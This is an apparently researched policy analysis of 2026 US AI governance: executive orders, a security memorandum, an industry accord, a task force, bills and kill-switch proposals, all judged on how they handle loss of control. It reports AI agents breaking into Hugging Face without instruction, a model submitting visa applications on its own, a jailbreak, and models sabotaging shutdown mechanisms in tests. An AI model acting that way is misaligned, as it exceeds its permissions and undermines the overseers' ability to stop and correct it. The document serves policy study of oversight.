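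The order does not mention misalignment. The benchmark should show whether a model can break into networks, and so how much damage it could do if it escaped control, but not whether it would try without instructions. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That wording describes a person using a tool, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them to.

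The 30-day window is also a poor fit for the July breach, because OpenAI's agents attacked while the company was running its own test. A developer could follow the whole procedure and still have agents break out before any official had seen the model.

The center does not appear in the order either. Trump told the agencies designing the scheme to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but he left Commerce off the list of those who advise the NSA on individual models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the assessments might still build on the center's existing evaluations.

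Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, took the order as a sign that the administration had become more cautious after giving companies considerable freedom. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in California Insider, was pleased that Trump had acknowledged a real threat but objected that the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could compel a company to act. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by disabling them for every customer, Hadas Gold reported for CNN in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026). Anthropic believed the government acted because it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software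 flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. If Anthropic was right about the reason, the government took one of its furthest-reaching actions against an AI model over possible misuse, while the agents' attacks that summer led to a voluntary agreement.

The other text from early June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), deals more directly with control. In it, Trump required that every AI system adopted for national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and he defined each term. A system is controllable if people can watch what it does and what results from it, and can correct it when necessary. Loss of control is very nearly the absence of that ability. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to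 what researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum is clearer than the Action Plan, which used "control" in three ways without defining any of them.

Trump also told agencies to prioritize research on these four properties, but only if money is available. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. If those methods follow the definitions, testers would have to check whether an operator can correct a misbehaving system, much as Apollo Research asked in 2025.

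However, the memorandum covers only systems the government uses. Its definition of "AI incident response" concerns degraded performance and lost or spilled data, including from technical malfunctions. The uploaded client folder would qualify if the firm were a security agency. An agent that works perfectly and attacks another organization would not clearly qualify, because its performance has not degraded and its owner has lost no data.

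Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen senior officials, not including the commerce secretary. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, which had made the old institute the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The center kept its agreements with companies but lost the presidential instruction to serve as that contact.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

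Officials finished the voluntary testing framework at about the time the order required. They reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog (Goryachev, 2026). OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents about two weeks earlier, so officials had time to address uninstructed behavior in the framework, but it is not known whether they did. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details remained confidential.

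In September a coalition of groups asked the White House to publish the text of its AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that members of Congress needed to see it in full while writing their own rules for frontier models, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. The request did not involve the classified benchmark. Officials could describe which dangers they test for, and so show whether misalignment is among them, without revealing any test questions.

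### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a secondhand summary in Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*, the companies should have internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of frontier models during training and use. In the Action Plan, "alignment" had referred to such things as allies' export policies, but the accord apparently uses the word as AI researchers do. The duty to monitor also begins before release, a period the June order barely covers.

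The same summary lists unauthorized access to technical systems among the dangers that need safeguards, along with cyber, biological and chemical threats. The phrase could refer to outsiders breaking into a company to steal a model, or to agents breaking into other people's systems. After the events of July, the signatories must have had agents at least partly in mind, but a company that only improved its defenses against theft could claim to have complied.

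According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, the Accord is one page long and asks for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls
- an internal safety team
- independent audits or evaluations
- a board committee that tracks whether the company fixes what the auditors find

Trump called it "morally binding", but the government cannot enforce it. The Associated Press reported that by November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

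Monitoring alignment is also harder than promising to do it. METR could form a view of the OpenAI agents' goals because it studied their behavior and reasoning in detail. A company that recorded only whether its agents passed their tests could report that it had monitored them, but it would have missed the message board. The published accounts mention no definition of alignment and no result that would require a company to stop.

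None of these accounts describes a role for the center in the Accord. The companies' own staff, the auditors they hire and their boards do the checking. Meta and Nvidia also signed although neither has announced a testing agreement with the center, while Microsoft has such an agreement but was not among the six signatories.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice chairs as Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. None of the officials named in press accounts of the task force comes from the center. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post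 report that intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, the center's main work.

The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model under test that was an agent, or something close to one. The model had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Ashley Gold's Semafor article *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). If nobody had told it to, the center would call this a control incident. It caused no obvious damage. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) reports that the task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

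The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day term that should end in mid-February 2027. According to a White House account reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. They agreed to create ways for companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", and Michael is to build the system. The reported charter also raises the question of whether companies should be legally required to report such events, so the members may yet recommend a requirement.

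A day later, the center and two security agencies published their practices for control incidents, which ask companies to report voluntarily to the center and the NSA. It is unclear from accounts of the task force how this channel fits with Michael's system, which sorts events differently. A jailbreak is misuse, a hack can come from a criminal or from an agent acting without instructions, and something like the visa applications would have to go under "other issues" in his system. If companies use only that system, the government may count incidents without separating the ones that bear on loss of control.

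The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". This puts control on the same level as the dangers Lutnick listed in 2025, at least as a subject for study, though the phrase could mean something narrower, such as who is responsible for a model and who may use it. The Associated Press noted that David Sacks, the investor who had warned against overzealous testing, now serves on Trump's technology advisory council. On November 8 the AP still described the report as commissioned, and no published version has turned up.

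| Text | Misalignment or control | Access without permission | Task for the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Covers people who use AI to break in | None; agencies consult the director of NIST |
| Security memorandum, June 2026 | Systems must be steerable and controllable | Limited to the government's own systems | None |
| Accord, September 2026 | Companies monitor alignment | Needs safeguards; unclear whether this includes agents | None reported |
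| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | "Model control and accountability" is one of three areas for a report | Companies are to report breaches and hacks | None reported |

Trump also took up the subject with China, and during President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, IANS reported. Analysts at IAPS had complained in 2025 that the race with China obscured a danger both countries face, and the channel is a small step toward treating it as a shared one.

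### Bills that name loss of control

Some members of Congress had addressed loss of control earlier and more directly than the White House. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which lists loss of control among the dangers the government should evaluate. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part before releasing them. The June order rules out this kind of precondition for release.

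Under the bill's definition, a loss-of-control scenario occurs whenever a system operates beyond the scope its designers intended. OpenAI's agents clearly qualify. An office agent that emails one unintended recipient may also qualify, and a program that recorded every such event would have trouble finding the serious ones. The center and its partners avoided this problem in October by limiting control incidents to "significant" uninstructed actions. The senators' compulsory testing would still cover cases that the center cannot, because a developer may refuse to give the center a model.

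The bill would put the work in a different department, so if Congress passed it without changing anything else, the center would become the weaker of two testing offices.

Calls for stronger measures grew in November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The article explained that Wang was not referring to ordinary AI, which Trump had renamed.

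### The case for self-policing and its critics

Trump's main argument against regulation is that it would hold the United States back in competition with China. Kupor made the fullest case for the present arrangement in an October interview with CNBC, which MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarized. He said that companies must test their products before release and tell the government when something goes wrong, that auditors could report to company boards, and that officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action. He added that a company that believes it cannot control a product should take existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility seriously.

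Kupor also promised that the government would not "just sit around" and wait for companies to vouch for themselves. This is more demanding than the Accord, which leaves out government checks. The center is the obvious candidate to do the checking, but its budget is small.

Liability law works for deviations, which are frequent and limited, but it is of little use against the permanent loss of control at the top of Apollo Research's scale. If agents break into a company, the victim can sue, and the cost gives developers a reason to take more care. No court could remedy a permanent loss of control afterward, and a developer that privately thinks one very unlikely will not spend much to prevent it.

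Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited its approach to managing risk and the Federal Reserve's as models. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that he may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such an organization, which writes rules and can fine or expel its members. But it works under a government regulator with its own legal powers, and the Accord provides no comparable oversight.

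Critics doubt that the companies can police themselves without such backing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that leaving tests to the developers, with no clear role for the government, weakens independent checks on systems that can cause real harm. The agency itself drew a comparison with car safety, where federal researchers crash the cars themselves, publish the data and set national standards. Among Democrats in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only good publicity.

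Not all critics want a single strong regulator. Nik Kairinos, who runs the company RAIDS AI, argued in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* that AI changes too fast for one body to police, and that a wide range of AI companies should scrutinize one another. The article counters that many of these companies have a financial interest in fast development. Rivals might be glad to expose each other's faults, but they would also know that their own would be exposed in turn.

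The administration has published little in defense of its secrecy, so its reasons have to be inferred from the June order, which classifies the hacking benchmark and promises developers confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property. Both measures make sense for testing hacking ability. A developer could train a model to do badly on a published benchmark and so escape the "covered" label, and companies would be reluctant to hand over unreleased models without a promise of confidentiality.

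The argument applies only partly to misalignment. Testers have good reason to hide the details of a test for deception, because models learn from text on the internet and a future model might recognize the test. They have much less reason to hide the result, which would help other developers and be of little use to criminals. OpenAI and METR published detailed findings about the Hugging Face attack within six weeks, while the government had told the center to stop publishing most of its assessments.

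The task force threatens companies that are slow to report, and one of its vice chairs runs the FTC, which can sue them. A company that finds an ambiguous event in its logs may therefore prefer to call it a software fault or not to investigate it closely. Treating late reports harshly helps only if officials can learn about incidents some other way, and at present they mostly can't.

### Doubts about shutdown powers

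Some lawmakers want the government to have the power to stop an AI system. *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares three proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. A similar bill by Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, failed on the Senate floor in September. Governor Gavin Newsom of California then told his administration to draft recommendations that include a kill switch. Under each proposal, developers would have to maintain a way to slow or shut down their systems, and the government could order them to use it in an emergency.

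These proposals address the half of the definition of loss of control that concerns people being unable to stop a system. The think tank's article makes several objections. A remote shutdown mechanism would attract hackers, and someone could fake an order to use it. Developers can already cut off a user, end an agent's session or take away its permissions, which may be a better response than turning off a model that many other people depend on. Nobody can recall an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to revoke credentials and rebuild systems, which a shutdown mechanism would not have done.

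The objection about open-weight models is the hardest to answer. The others mostly show that a shutdown switch is not enough, which its supporters can accept. The claim that developers can already intervene also assumes that the system will not interfere, but models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in test environments. A law could require companies to show regularly that their shutdown procedures work against an agent that resists, which would be useful even if no official ever ordered a shutdown.

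Even with full emergency powers, an official would not have known which company to give orders to in the four days before OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Using such powers would first require fast reporting and traceable agent identities.

Trump has moved in the other direction on military systems. In the June memorandum, he told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. That keeps a vendor from switching off a weapon during a war. It also means that a developer who discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model would have to make an official understand the danger and get their consent before stopping the model.
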